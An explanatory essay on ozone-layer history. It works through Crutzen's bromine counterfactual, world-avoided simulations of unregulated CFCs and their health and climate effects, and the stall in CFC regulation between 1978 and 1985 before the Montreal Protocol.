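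Crutzen's "almost a hundred" is well above the values that assessors now use for how many times more ozone a bromine atom destroys than a chlorine atom. *The return to 1980 stratospheric halogen levels* (Lickley, Daniel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the methods of the assessments from 2006 to 2022 and gives the usual values as 60 for middle latitudes and 65 for polar regions. The 2022 assessment is the most recent full one, and the next should appear at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*.

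### If a tenth of the chlorine had been bromine

A simple calculation shows how much difference a partial switch might have made. Suppose that bromine had replaced one in ten of the chlorine atoms that CFCs carried into the stratosphere by the mid-1970s. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- **CFCs.** Lovelock's 50 parts per trillion of CFC-11 is representative of the whole atmosphere, and CFC-12 was twice as abundant. CFC-11 has three chlorine atoms per molecule and CFC-12 has two, so together they carried 3 × 50 + 2 × 100 = 350 parts per trillion of chlorine. Other CFCs are left out.
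- **Delay.** Air takes about three years to reach the relevant part of the stratosphere, the lag that the 2006 and 2010 assessments used. Measurements from the early 1970s therefore describe the stratosphere of the mid-1970s.
- **Other chlorine.** Natural sources supplied 500 parts per trillion, which follows from Crutzen's estimate that about 3,000 parts per trillion was six times the natural level. Lovelock's team also found 71 parts per trillion of carbon tetrachloride, a solvent with four chlorine atoms per molecule, which adds 284.
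- **Other bromine.** Natural sources supplied 10 parts per trillion, a round figure.
- **Weighting.** One bromine atom counts as 60 chlorine atoms.
- **Behaviour.** The bromine compounds last as long as the CFCs they replace and break down in the same way. Every atom counts in full, whether or not it has yet broken free.
- **The 1990s peak.** Chlorine reached 3,700 parts per trillion and bromine 20. Both are round figures somewhat above the 2020 levels that Salawitch and colleagues give, because NOAA dates the peak in the lower atmosphere to about 1994.

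The peak then comes to 3,700 + 60 × 20 = 4,900 parts per trillion of equivalent chlorine. In the mid-1970s, the other sources contribute 500 + 284 + 60 × 10 = 1,384. With a tenth of the CFC chlorine replaced, the industrial gases contribute:

315 + 60 × 35 = 2,415

Without any bromine, these compounds would have contributed 350. Replacing a tenth of their chlorine atoms with bromine makes them almost seven times as destructive and raises the total from about 1,730 to about 3,800, or 78% of the actual 1990s peak.

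The result depends heavily on the year, because CFCs were accumulating quickly. *Physics Today* puts world production at about a million tons a year from 1974 to 1990. If all of that escaped, it would add roughly 100 parts per trillion of chlorine to the atmosphere each year, doubling the CFC total in three or four years. The table shows both dates, with the other sources held constant.

| Share of CFC chlorine replaced by bromine | Mid-1970s, parts per trillion | Share of 1990s peak | Late 1970s, parts per trillion | Share of 1990s peak |
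|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,730 | 35% | 2,080 | 43% |
| A tenth | 3,800 | 78% | 6,210 | 127% |
| All | 22,400 | 460% | 43,400 | 890% |

If bromine had replaced a tenth of the chlorine atoms, equivalent chlorine would have exceeded its actual 1990s peak before 1980. Using a different bromine factor for both the peak and the 1970s makes little difference to this result. The mid-1970s total would be 68% of the peak with a factor of 45, and 98% with a factor of 100.

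However, a tenth would not have produced Crutzen's catastrophe, a hole everywhere and in all seasons. The real peak in the 1990s came with a severe hole over Antarctica in spring and much smaller losses elsewhere, so the middle row of the table describes something like the 1990s arriving about two decades early. Crutzen's catastrophe would have required something closer to the bottom row.

That row is also the least reliable. Klobas and colleagues deliberately added so little gas that ozone fell by less than 1%, and the resulting ratio may not hold for much larger amounts of bromine. Part of bromine's potency comes from reacting with chlorine monoxide, which would be scarce in a world that made no CFCs. The true total could be well below 460% of the peak and still be disastrous.

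### Were the two elements interchangeable?

Some popular accounts present the choice of chlorine as a matter of chance. A Mother Jones post quotes an article by the journalist Brad Plumer, which says that DuPont happened to use chlorine and that "as far as anyone could tell, the two elements were interchangeable." Plumer's article also attributes to Crutzen a factor of 45, about half the figure in the published version of his lecture. After a reader objected, Mother Jones added a footnote acknowledging that DuPont used chlorine because it cost less.

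Bromine has always been scarcer and more expensive than chlorine. Seawater contains nearly 300 times as much chloride as bromide by mass. Bromine atoms are also more than twice as heavy as chlorine atoms, so a kilogram of a bromine compound contains fewer molecules than a kilogram of its chlorine equivalent. A company selling millions of spray cans would have needed a reason to pay more for bromine compounds.

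Bromine compounds also behave differently from their chlorine counterparts. CFC-12 was the standard gas in household refrigerators. Replacing one or both of its chlorine atoms with bromine gives two halons that companies manufactured. The table compares these three compounds with halon-1301, the most durable of the common halons. The lifetimes of CFC-12 and halon-1301 come from Lickley and colleagues, and the other figures are standard reference values.

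| Compound | Formula | Boiling point | Atmospheric lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | CF₂Cl₂ | −30°C | 102 years |
| Halon-1211 | CF₂ClBr | −4°C | 16 years |
| Halon-1202 | CF₂Br₂ | 23°C | About 2.5 years |
| Halon-1301 | CF₃Br | −58°C | 72 years |

A refrigerant cools by boiling at low temperature, so its boiling point largely determines where engineers can use it. Halon-1211 would have had to boil below atmospheric pressure to keep a freezer cold, so any leak would have let air in. Halon-1202 boils at almost the same temperature as CFC-11, which manufacturers used to blow foam, but is more toxic. Halon-1301 is safe enough to release in an occupied room during a fire, but a household refrigerator using it would have needed to withstand much higher pressure.

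These differences mean that bromine could not simply have replaced chlorine, but a bromine industry was still possible. Halon-1301 was also sold as a refrigerant, under the name R-13B1, for equipment that had to reach very low temperatures. Engineers could therefore build cooling systems around a bromine compound when its properties suited the job, and they would have had good reason to design more of them if bromine had been cheaper than chlorine.

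Atmospheric lifetime is a more serious problem for Crutzen's counterfactual. Carbon-bromine bonds are weaker than carbon-chlorine bonds, so sunlight in the lower atmosphere can destroy some bromine compounds before they reach the stratosphere. The calculation above left out this loss because it assumed that the bromine gases lasted as long as CFCs.

In a fast-growing industry, though, a short lifetime gives less protection than one might expect. If emissions grow at a steady yearly rate *g* and the gas has a lifetime of *τ* years, the amount in the air settles at:

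amount = yearly emissions ÷ (g + 1/τ)

*The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* (Guan, Santer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CFC concentrations totalled less than 10 parts per trillion in 1950. That is at most 30 parts per trillion of chlorine, and reaching 350 by about 1972 required growth of about 12% a year. With 12% annual growth, the air would hold 7.7 years' worth of CFC-12 emissions at the then-current level, but only 1.9 years' worth of halon-1202, which is shorter-lived. Equal emissions would therefore give halon-1202 a quarter of CFC-12's concentration, but each of its bromine atoms would destroy as much ozone as 60 chlorine atoms. Atom for atom, halon-1202 emissions would still have been about 15 times as destructive as CFC-12 emissions.

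Halons also show the effect of a small bromine industry. Bromine was worth its cost in these firefighting chemicals because it interrupts the chemistry of a flame. In 2020, bromine from natural and industrial sources made up only about 0.6% of the chlorine and bromine atoms entering the stratosphere, but about a quarter of the equivalent chlorine, a measure that weights each atom by how effectively it destroys ozone.

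So DuPont's choice was less accidental than the popular story suggests. The world was lucky that the cheaper and more convenient element was also the less destructive one. No company chose chlorine to protect the ozone layer, and prices and boiling points could just as easily have favoured bromine. The objections about cost and engineering don't apply to Crutzen's second version, in which chlorine itself behaves like bromine.

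### Would faster loss have been noticed sooner?

A bromine industry would have destroyed ozone sooner, but the damage would have been easier to see. People might then have stopped the industry while it was still small. This is the best reply to Crutzen, and it is partly right.

Ozone loss began long before anyone noticed it. Guan and colleagues, including Susan Solomon, modeled what satellites as good as today's would have detected if they had monitored ozone from 1950. They ran a climate and chemistry model 16 times with slightly different starting conditions, to separate the effect of industrial gases from natural variation. Human-caused loss would have stood out in the tropical upper stratosphere by 1957. Carbon tetrachloride was the main cause, because factories had used it as a solvent for decades before CFCs became common.

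The instruments of the 1950s could not have detected that loss. They measured total ozone overhead, and in the simulations, natural variation in the total was at least twice as large as the depletion at every latitude between 1950 and 1960. Even with perfect instruments, the loss in the lower stratosphere over Antarctica would not have stood out until 1976.

If bromine had replaced all the chlorine in CFCs, then on the assumptions used above, equivalent chlorine would have passed its 1990s peak once the industrial gases supplied 59 parts per trillion of bromine. With growth of 12% a year, the stratosphere would have reached that level around 1960, or somewhat later if the gases were short-lived. Observers using Dobson's instruments would probably have seen total ozone falling during the 1960s, well before the date Crutzen gave for his global hole.

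Crutzen's own premise also suggests that the cause might have been easier to find. The Antarctic hole puzzled scientists because it depended on reactions on cloud particles, which they had mostly ignored. Bromine destroys ozone through reactions between gases, the kind that Molina and Rowland could analyse in 1974 without having observed any loss. Klobas and colleagues credit a 1975 paper with the finding that bromine stays active. Crutzen also noted that scientists needed only about two years to identify the main processes once they knew about the Antarctic hole.

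But those two years came after a decade of intensive work on chlorine. When Crutzen began his career in the 1960s, models of ozone chemistry covered only oxygen and some hydrogen compounds. His first paper on nitrogen oxides came out in 1970, and Lovelock measured CFC-11 after that. If scientists had seen ozone falling in 1965, they would have had good records of the loss but few ideas about its cause. They might have blamed the Sun, nuclear tests or their own instruments.

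How much the damage grew in the meantime would depend on how long they took and how fast the industry was expanding. If the amount of gas in the air grows at a yearly rate *g*, then after a delay of *T* years:

amount after the delay = amount at the first warning × (1 + g)^T

This formula does not include bromine's potency. A gas 60 times as destructive reaches any given level of damage earlier, but during the delay the damage grows by the same proportion as it would with a weaker gas. Potency does change the date of the warning, and therefore how advanced the science is and how fast the industry is growing at that point.

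Eleven years passed between the report of the Antarctic hole in 1985 and the end of CFC production in developed countries. Crutzen's account suggests that active chlorine was growing by a little over 4% a year at the time, which would raise the amount by about half over eleven years. At the 12% annual growth of the 1950s and 1960s, the same delay would multiply it by about 3.5. The delay might well have been longer then, because scientists would have had less chemistry to build on. But fewer people would have depended on the products, and a ban would have cost less.

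Detection would not have guaranteed a ban. Guan and colleagues say we cannot know whether earlier knowledge of ozone loss would have changed how people used these chemicals. The length of the crisis would also have depended on which compounds industry had adopted. After a ban, about 63% of the halon-1202 in the air would have disappeared in two and a half years. With a gas as long-lived as halon-1301, the same decline would have taken 72 years.

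## What would have happened without the treaty

Crutzen imagined a different chemical industry, but a more common counterfactual is the real industry without the treaty. Both readings depend on how much harm unregulated CFCs would have done. If the harm would have been mild, the treaty achieved little and the world had little to escape from.

Scientists study this question with "world avoided" models, which simulate a future in which governments never controlled ozone-depleting substances. Building one takes three steps:

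1. Researchers choose how fast production grows. The main studies use 3% a year, which NASA Earth Observatory gives as the growth rate just before regulation in the late 1980s.
2. They feed the resulting gases into a model of the atmosphere. A chemistry-climate model calculates winds, chemical reactions and heating by sunlight together, so that each affects the others. Ozone warms the air around it by absorbing sunlight, so losing ozone cools the stratosphere. The cooling changes the winds and can speed up further loss.
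3. They run the same model with the treaty's controls in place. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the controls.

The assumed growth rate matters more the longer a run lasts. At 3% a year, production doubles in 23 years and grows tenfold in the 78 years from 1987 to 2065. Total production over that period would be about 310 times the 1987 amount, compared with 78 times if production stayed level. A 3% rate is low compared with the roughly 12% annual growth of the 1950s and 1960s. But world production was roughly level between 1974 and 1990, so steady growth until 2065 was far from certain.

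### A global collapse by the 2060s

The best-known simulation comes from Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* It runs from 1975 to 2065. Global average ozone falls 17% below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67% below it by 2065, to roughly 100 Dobson units.

Without the treaty, severe ozone loss would have begun at the poles. By 2020, an ozone hole would have formed every year over the Arctic as well as the Antarctic, and severe polar losses would later have lasted all year. By 2040, according to NASA Earth Observatory, ozone would have been below 220 Dobson units worldwide. The UV index, a scale of how strongly sunlight damages skin and eyes, would have reached 15 at noon on a clear summer day in mid-latitude cities, where 10 counts as extreme today. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn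 would have more than doubled in northern mid-latitude summers.

In the tropical lower stratosphere, by contrast, ozone holds steady until about 2053, then falls almost to zero by 2058. Newman and colleagues trace the collapse to a change in circulation that makes air over the tropics rise faster and cool. Eventually the air is cold enough for the reactions that open the Antarctic hole, which take place on particles, to begin there too. Richard Stolarski, a member of the team, had not expected this. He told Live Science's *Earth's Future* that the quantities "may not be absolutely correct" but that the basic results were clear.

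A later simulation with a different model gave a similar result. In *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (Young, Harper and colleagues, 2021), the global average for ozone falls to 90 Dobson units by 2100 without the treaty, compared with 325 with it. Even the tropical average falls to 115, close to the lowest readings in a typical Antarctic ozone hole today.

### Damage already avoided by 2013

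A forecast for 2065 can't be checked, but some of the years in which the treaty prevented ozone loss have already passed. In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015) estimated what the ozone layer would have looked like by 2013 if production of ozone-depleting substances had grown by 3% a year after 1987.

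Their model calculated only the chemistry and the movement of gases, using winds and temperatures that meteorologists had reconstructed for each day from 1979 to 2013. Using reconstructed weather matters in the Arctic, where ozone loss depends on how cold a particular winter is. It also let the researchers check the model against satellite measurements, which it closely reproduced when they put in the real concentrations of CFCs and other gases.

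The Arctic winter of 2010–11 was unusually cold. Satellites recorded a minimum ozone level of about 230 Dobson units, just above the threshold for an ozone hole. Without the treaty, the same weather would have produced a minimum below 120 and a hole of nearly 20 million square kilometres, as large as the Antarctic holes of the 1990s and 2000s. Smaller Arctic holes would have appeared in many other recent winters. The Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and ozone loss over the northern middle latitudes would have more than doubled, to about 15%.

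Because the model uses real weather, the weather in it cannot respond to the extra ozone loss. Chipperfield and colleagues expect this to make their estimate for Antarctica slightly too low. Their results are still the most reliable of the world-avoided findings, because they cover only 26 years of assumed growth, during which production roughly doubles, and come from a model that passed a test against observations.

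### Skin cancer, plants and warming

In the same simulation, sunburning ultraviolet in 2011 would have been 8–12% stronger in the most populated parts of Australia and New Zealand, and over 14% stronger in the United Kingdom. Chipperfield and colleagues cite an estimate that a 5% increase eventually raises the incidence of the two most common skin cancers, squamous cell carcinoma by about 15% and basal cell carcinoma by about 8%, if people's habits stay the same. If the effect grows in proportion, 14% more ultraviolet would mean about 40% more squamous cell and 20% more basal cell cancers. The effect on melanoma, which kills more of the people who get it, is less certain.

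Estimates of cancers avoided differ widely, largely because they cover different periods. Van Dijk and colleagues, whose work Chipperfield's team cites, estimate that very roughly 2 million will be avoided by 2030, or about 14% fewer cases a year. Willi and colleagues cite modelling by the US Environmental Protection Agency in which more than 280 million cases and about 1.6 million deaths are avoided in the United States alone, from an analysis that values health benefits out to 2165. Skin cancer can take decades to develop, so long-range totals include many cases caused by ultraviolet exposure late in this century, the period for which the assumption of uncontrolled growth is hardest to believe.

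Ultraviolet radiation also harms plants, which absorb carbon dioxide as they grow. Young and colleagues linked several models to estimate how this damage would have affected the climate. An atmospheric model calculated the ozone loss and the resulting ultraviolet levels. A land-surface model then reduced plants' carbon uptake by 3% for every 10% increase in plant-damaging ultraviolet, a ratio drawn from experiments. Finally, a carbon-cycle model calculated how much the reduced uptake would raise atmospheric carbon dioxide and temperature.

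In the simulation without the treaty, the world's plants take up 12 billion tonnes of carbon a year by the end of the century, compared with 77 billion with the treaty. Plants and soils hold 580 billion tonnes less carbon. That leaves about 190 parts per million more carbon dioxide in the air, which adds 0.85°C of warming. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases and add another 1.7°C directly, for a total of about 2.5°C.

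The figure for plants is the less certain of the two, because researchers know little about how plants respond to such high doses of ultraviolet or whether they would adapt. The team repeated the calculation assuming that plants respond only a tenth as strongly. Land still held 325 billion tonnes less carbon than in the run with the treaty, which added 0.5°C of warming, because small yearly losses add up over decades as ultraviolet rises.

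More recent simulations show a similar total warming. A scientific panel of the UN Environment Programme reviewed them in *Environmental consequences of interacting effects of changes in stratospheric ozone, ultraviolet radiation, and climate* (Neale, Hylander and colleagues, 2025). Continued emissions would have warmed the world by 2.3°C over this century, and parts of the Arctic by up to 12°C. Rainfall would have decreased in southern Europe and Chile and increased in India and the Sahel.

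### Would nobody have reacted?

All these simulations assume that people keep making more CFCs however much damage they see. The table combines results from Chipperfield's team (the 2011 row), Newman's team and NASA. The last column follows from 3% annual growth.

| Year | Damage in the simulation | Yearly production, compared with 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | A deep ozone hole over the Arctic | 2 times |
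| 2020 | 17% of global ozone lost | 2.7 times |
| 2040 | Ozone below 220 Dobson units worldwide | 4.8 times |
| 2058 | Almost no ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere | 8 times |
| 2065 | 67% of global ozone lost | 10 times |

Governments would have reached the last row only by letting production grow for decades, even as ozone holes opened over both poles and ultraviolet then rose to unprecedented levels in their own cities. Chipperfield and colleagues call it "quite unlikely" that emissions would have grown like this until mid-century without some policy response. Young and colleagues describe their scenario as a worst case and think damage to vegetation and crops would probably have prompted action long before 2100.

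The objection is weaker against the results for 2013, but it still applies, because even the shorter simulation assumes that governments would have ignored the Antarctic hole for more than 25 years.

A late response would not have repaired the damage quickly. Based on the lifetimes that Salawitch and colleagues give, about 60% of the CFC-12 in the air and nearly 40% of the CFC-11 would remain 50 years after all emissions stopped. Leaks from old equipment would slow the decline further. If governments had waited for the Arctic hole of 2011 before acting, people born that year would have lived most of their lives under a badly depleted ozone layer.

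### What other action might have prevented

A fair estimate of the treaty's effect has to account for what people would have done without it. The simulation by Chipperfield's team already does some of this. It departs from history only after 1987, so both runs include the earlier boycotts and bans on spray cans, and their effects are not attributed to the treaty.

More national bans would surely have followed the discovery of the ozone hole, but the earlier bans had limited effect. Willi and colleagues report that new uses and growth in existing ones offset the first bans on CFC sprays. If a ban halves production and production then grows 3% a year, it returns to its original level in 23 years. Consumers had little power over the remaining uses, such as the solvent used to clean a radio's circuit boards. Countries acting alone would also have lacked the treaty's trade rules to stop factories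 from moving abroad.

Slower growth in CFC production would have greatly reduced ozone loss, even without the treaty. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continuing to produce CFC-11 and CFC-12 at 1977 levels would eventually reduce global ozone by 5 to 7%, according to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*. That estimate was probably too low, because chemists did not yet understand the reactions on polar clouds. Even so, the gap between it and a loss of 67% suggests that the global collapse depends mainly on decades of compound growth. National measures that held production level might have prevented the collapse but left the Antarctic hole in place indefinitely.

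The most plausible alternative is perhaps a similar treaty signed later. Young and colleagues suggest modelling a "Montreal delayed" scenario, and a rough calculation gives an idea of the result. CFC production in the 1980s was enough to add about 100 parts per trillion of chlorine to the air each year. If production had grown by 3% a year for *D* more years before an equally strict treaty, the extra chlorine would be:

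extra chlorine = 100 × (1.03 + 1.03² + … + 1.03^D)

A ten-year delay raises the peak by a third, from the actual level of about 3,700 parts per trillion to about 4,900. A twenty-year delay raises it by three-quarters, to about 6,500. The formula leaves out natural removal, which would lower these figures, and the larger stock of gas in equipment, which would raise them. Both peaks are well below the 9,000 parts per trillion that one earlier world-avoided study assumed for 2030.

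Willi and colleagues modelled the opposite case, in which governments began replacing CFCs in 1975 instead of 1987, using technology that was already available or soon would be. They assumed that replacement would be as fast as it later was under the treaty, and left other ozone-depleting substances unchanged. Equivalent chlorine over the middle latitudes would have peaked about 20% lower and returned to its 1980 level about 20 years sooner. Over the poles, the peak would have been about 30% lower and the ozone hole would have closed about 25 years sooner.

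On this evidence, the treaty probably prevented several decades of deeper ozone loss, with an Arctic hole in cold years and more skin cancer. That is a large achievement, though smaller than preventing a global collapse, and it supports the reassuring reading even if governments would have acted before 2065 without the treaty. It also weakens one form of the alarming reading, because the damage from chlorine would have grown over decades and given governments repeated chances to act. In Crutzen's bromine world, by contrast, the damage would have come before scientists could explain it.

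The 1975 scenario better supports the alarming reading. Even with such an early start, equivalent chlorine over the poles would have reached about its actual 1985 level, which was high enough for an ozone hole. It was therefore already too late to prevent one when Molina and Rowland published their warning.

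## Why regulation stalled between 1978 and 1985

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol more than thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper of June 1974. The response looks fast if it is measured from May 1985, when British scientists reported the ozone hole, 28 months before the signing.

The first restrictions on CFCs came fairly quickly, and then progress almost stopped. By 1980 several governments had banned CFCs from most spray cans because of a forecast of ozone depletion, but they added very little over the next five years. Florian Jehn, in a blog post comparing ozone with climate policy, describes the movement towards a treaty as slow at first and then much faster, which doesn't reflect the early restrictions. Both readings of the ozone case have to account for the stall, because governments already had a warning and mostly did not act on it.

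Pressure from industry encouraged deadlock over controls, according to *Edward A. Parson. 1993. Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2011), a reader's summary of a chapter by Parson. Shrinking forecasts of ozone loss, fading public interest, a new US president and two rival plans for a treaty also contributed.

### The spray-can bans

Companies began to abandon CFC sprays before governments required it. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs as propellants, and other companies followed. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, say this put as much as 25% of DuPont's CFC business at risk. DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, had asked politicians to wait two or three years for better science and promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or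 the environment. Meanwhile, legislators in a dozen states introduced bills to regulate CFCs, and Oregon banned them in sprays.

In March 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration banned CFC propellants in all but "essential" products. The ban began that October, according to a list of press releases on EPA's history page. Sprays accounted for more than half of American CFC consumption in the early 1970s. EPA reported in the Federal Register (1987) that this use fell by about 95%.

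Sweden and Norway also banned CFC sprays. EPA's deputy administrator, Barbara Blum, told a meeting in Oslo that Canada's ban was due to take effect in May 1980 (*Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*, 1980). The 1978 date that Willi and colleagues give for North America therefore fits the United States better than Canada.

The European Community, then nine countries, agreed only to cut CFC use in sprays to 30% below the 1976 level by June 1981 and to curb investment in new CFC plants. Benedick thought the Community showed "scant interest" in the problem, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019). European producers kept their spray market, but Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that US manufacturers lost about 20% of the global CFC market because of the American ban.

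### The shrinking forecasts

The US National Academy of Sciences published four estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if it kept releasing CFCs at the current rate. The first two figures in the table come from Jacobs (1980), *New assessments of ozone depletion*, and the others from a timeline by the New Jersey Institute of Technology. *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* gives a slightly narrower range for 1982, 5 to 7%.

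| Academy report | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The estimate more than doubled in three years, then fell by about four-fifths over the next five. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical account, says that predictions "fluctuated wildly".

UNEP's *Report of the Working Group* (1984) records how Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist, explained the fall in predicted ozone loss to treaty negotiators in Geneva that October. One cause was better knowledge of the chemistry. The models depended on the speeds of many reactions, which determine how much chlorine stays active. Watson described a test case in which production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 stayed at its 1977 rate and no other gas changed. About five years earlier, models had predicted an 18% loss for this case. By 1984 they predicted 3 to 5%. The case itself was the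 same, so the whole drop came from revised chemistry.

The other cause was that modellers had begun to include other gases. Carbon dioxide and methane were also accumulating, and both tend to raise total ozone. The models predicted that if these two gases and nitrous oxide kept increasing, total ozone would not fall over the next few decades. Even if emissions of CFC-11 and CFC-12 grew by 3% a year, the models predicted that total ozone would be only 3.5% lower by 2050.

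That last figure was far too low. Newman's team later found a much larger and earlier loss at the same growth rate, although their simulation covered more chemicals. The 1984 models left out the reactions on polar clouds.

Negotiators couldn't have known about the missing reactions, but they heard several other reasons for caution. One delegate pointed out that the low forecasts assumed methane would keep rising, and that scientists had measured it for only six or seven years. The models also predicted that ozone would decrease above 30 kilometres and increase lower down, which could alter the climate even if total ozone stayed the same. An appendix to the National Academies' 1982 report criticized researchers for focusing too narrowly on the total.

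Watson also warned that ozone loss might not stay proportional to the amount of chlorine. Nitrogen oxides help keep chlorine inactive, but they could not absorb the excess once chlorine became about as abundant as they were, and ozone would then fall much faster. In the models, if methane and nitrous oxide stayed constant, ozone loss exceeded 10% when chlorine reached 15,000 to 20,000 parts per trillion. This danger was real but distant, since chlorine peaked in the 1990s at no more than a quarter of that level.

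### Public concern faded and other uses grew

The ban on CFCs in spray cans ended the use that people saw every day and could most easily give up. Canada's delegate to the treaty talks said that alternatives for sprays cost even less than CFCs, while those for refrigeration and plastic foam were expensive. People had less reason to notice the remaining uses, and more reason to defend them.

The ban also appeared to have met public concerns about safety, according to *Ozone depletion revisited*, an article on EPA's next proposal. Maxwell and Briscoe think interest fell so far that industry no longer needed a lobbying organisation to hold off further rules.

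Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, warned negotiators in January 1985 that the figures for total production were misleading (UNEP, *Final Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group*, 1985). Production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1983 was 21% below its 1974 peak, but since 1976 use in sprays had fallen by 51% while all other uses had risen by 36%. Production grew by about 7% in 1983, and both kinds of use increased.

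A rough calculation shows what these percentages mean. If total use in 1976 is set at 100, of which sprays made up about 58, Tolba's figures give:

| Use | 1976 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Sprays | 58 | 28 |
| Everything else | 42 | 57 |
| Total | 100 | 85 |

A rise of 36% in seven years is about 4.5% a year. At that rate, the other uses alone would have reached 100 in 1996 even if every CFC spray can had disappeared in 1983, so the bans had gained only about twenty years.

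According to the summary of Parson's chapter, American and world production passed their pre-ban levels in 1984. That date looks too early for CFC-11 and CFC-12, because by Tolba's figures their production would have had to grow by more than a quarter in one year to regain its 1974 peak. Parson may have counted other CFCs, such as the solvent CFC-113, whose concentration in the air was rising by about 10% a year. EPA reported in December 1987 that total production had passed its pre-1974 level.

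Even when production fell, concentrations of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in the air kept rising, by 5% a year from 1978 to 1985, because factories were still adding the gases much faster than they broke down.

### The American freeze that never took effect

EPA had planned to regulate the other uses. At the Oslo meeting in April 1980, Blum announced that the United States would propose limiting CFC production to its 1979 level, about 250,000 tonnes a year, which was more than a quarter of world production in 1977. She cited the Academy's forecast of a 16% loss of ozone, which she said would increase harmful ultraviolet radiation by 44%.

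On 7 October 1980 EPA published an advance notice, an early step in US rulemaking in which an agency describes what it is considering and asks for comments. The notice discussed an immediate freeze and a system of marketable permits, in which the government sets the total and companies buy and sell shares of it. A foam maker with a cheap alternative can sell its permits to a refrigerator maker without one, so the cheapest reductions happen first.

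Palmer and Quinn (1981), in *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap*, estimated that holding production at its 1980 level would cost the US economy a total of between $275 million and $342 million over the decade. That was modest for an industry that DuPont said contributed $8 billion a year. But the cap would also have raised CFC prices, transferring up to $4 billion from the businesses and customers who used CFCs to other parts of the economy. The users therefore had far more to lose than the country as a whole. DuPont helped bring users and producers together in a new trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist EPA's plan.

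Ronald Reagan won the presidential election a month after the notice appeared, and the freeze never became a rule. Maxwell and Briscoe describe his administration as unsympathetic to wider regulation. EPA gave other reasons in the Federal Register: newer models showed that other gases might offset the effect of CFCs, worldwide CFC use was fairly constant, and a weak economy had slowed the growth of uses other than sprays.

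The dates suggest that politics mattered as well as science. The Academy's estimate was still 16.5% when Reagan took office in January 1981, and its lower estimate did not appear until March 1982. However, scientists would have known about some of the new chemistry before the Academy published it, and EPA could hardly have finished a complicated rule in a year. The new science gave the administration a good reason not to revive the freeze, but it probably doesn't explain why work on the freeze lapsed.

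Regulation stalled even though the law allowed EPA to act. In 1977 Congress had authorized EPA to regulate any substance that it could "reasonably" expect to affect the stratosphere and endanger public health. EPA did not have to prove that ozone loss had begun. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, relied on this law when it sued in 1984 to force EPA to regulate.

### Why DuPont stopped looking for substitutes

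By the late 1970s, DuPont's scientists had identified several possible replacements for CFCs, but all were too toxic or too expensive. In the early 1980s, with the forecasts falling and no new rules expected, the company stopped funding the research. Richard Heckert, a senior executive, later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

Heckert's explanation is plausible. The spray ban had left American producers with more factories than they needed, and CFC prices barely kept up with inflation for more than a decade. No customer would pay extra for a substitute while cheap CFCs remained legal.

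Companies had no reason to develop substitutes until governments restricted CFCs, and governments were reluctant to restrict CFCs while most uses had no affordable substitute. Only a government could end this deadlock, because a company that acted alone would have lost its customers. DuPont resumed work on substitutes later in the decade, around the time it endorsed international limits.

### Two plans for a treaty

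In April 1980 UNEP's Governing Council, the body of governments that directs it, recommended that countries significantly cut their use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 and stop adding production capacity. These recommendations were not binding. In 1981 the Council decided to begin work on a treaty, and negotiators first met in Stockholm in January 1982. By late 1984 they had split into two camps, each supporting roughly half of what the Council had recommended.

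Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the United States, often called the Toronto group, concentrated on sprays. By January 1985 a sixth country had joined them. Their draft let each country choose one of four commitments:

- cut CFC use in sprays by 80% within four years, and count exports towards the same limit within six
- ban all but essential CFC sprays within four years, and their export within six
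- cut use in sprays by 70%, with exports again counted after six years, and add no production capacity
- cut total CFC use by 20% within four years

The European Community wanted every country to stop adding capacity to produce CFC-11 and CFC-12 and to cut their use in aerosol sprays by 30% from the 1976 level.

Each camp was asking the rest of the world to adopt measures it had already taken itself, so each plan would have placed most of the burden on the other camp. The Toronto group measured its cuts from each country's year of highest use, so a country that had already banned CFC sprays would have little or nothing left to do. The European plan closely followed the Community's own rules of 1980.

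The two sides also criticised each other's plans on the merits, and much of the criticism was right. The Community had the capacity to produce 480,000 tonnes a year, and its delegate acknowledged that production could grow by half before reaching that limit. The American delegate warned that the ozone layer might suffer irreparable damage before then. The European delegate replied that the Toronto plan was little more than a short-term ban on sprays and did not limit the uses that were growing.

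The two plans can be compared using a hypothetical country that makes 100 units of CFCs a year, a third of them for sprays, and has the capacity to make 150. Without controls, all uses grow by 4.5% a year. Under the spray plan, the country cuts spray use by 80% within four years and holds it there, but does not restrict other uses. Under the capacity plan, production can grow to 150 units. The example leaves out the 30% cut in sprays that the Community's members were already due to have made.

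| Years after the start | No controls | Spray plan | Capacity plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 125 | 90 | 125 |
| 10 | 155 | 110 | 150 |
| 20 | 241 | 167 | 150 |
| 30 | 375 | 256 | 150 |

The capacity plan has no effect for the first nine years, but it is the only one of the two that ever stops production from growing. The spray plan keeps yearly production lower than the capacity plan does for about 17 years, until growth in other uses outweighs the saving. Because CFCs last so long, the total released matters more than the amount released in any one year, and the spray plan keeps that total lower for about 28 years.

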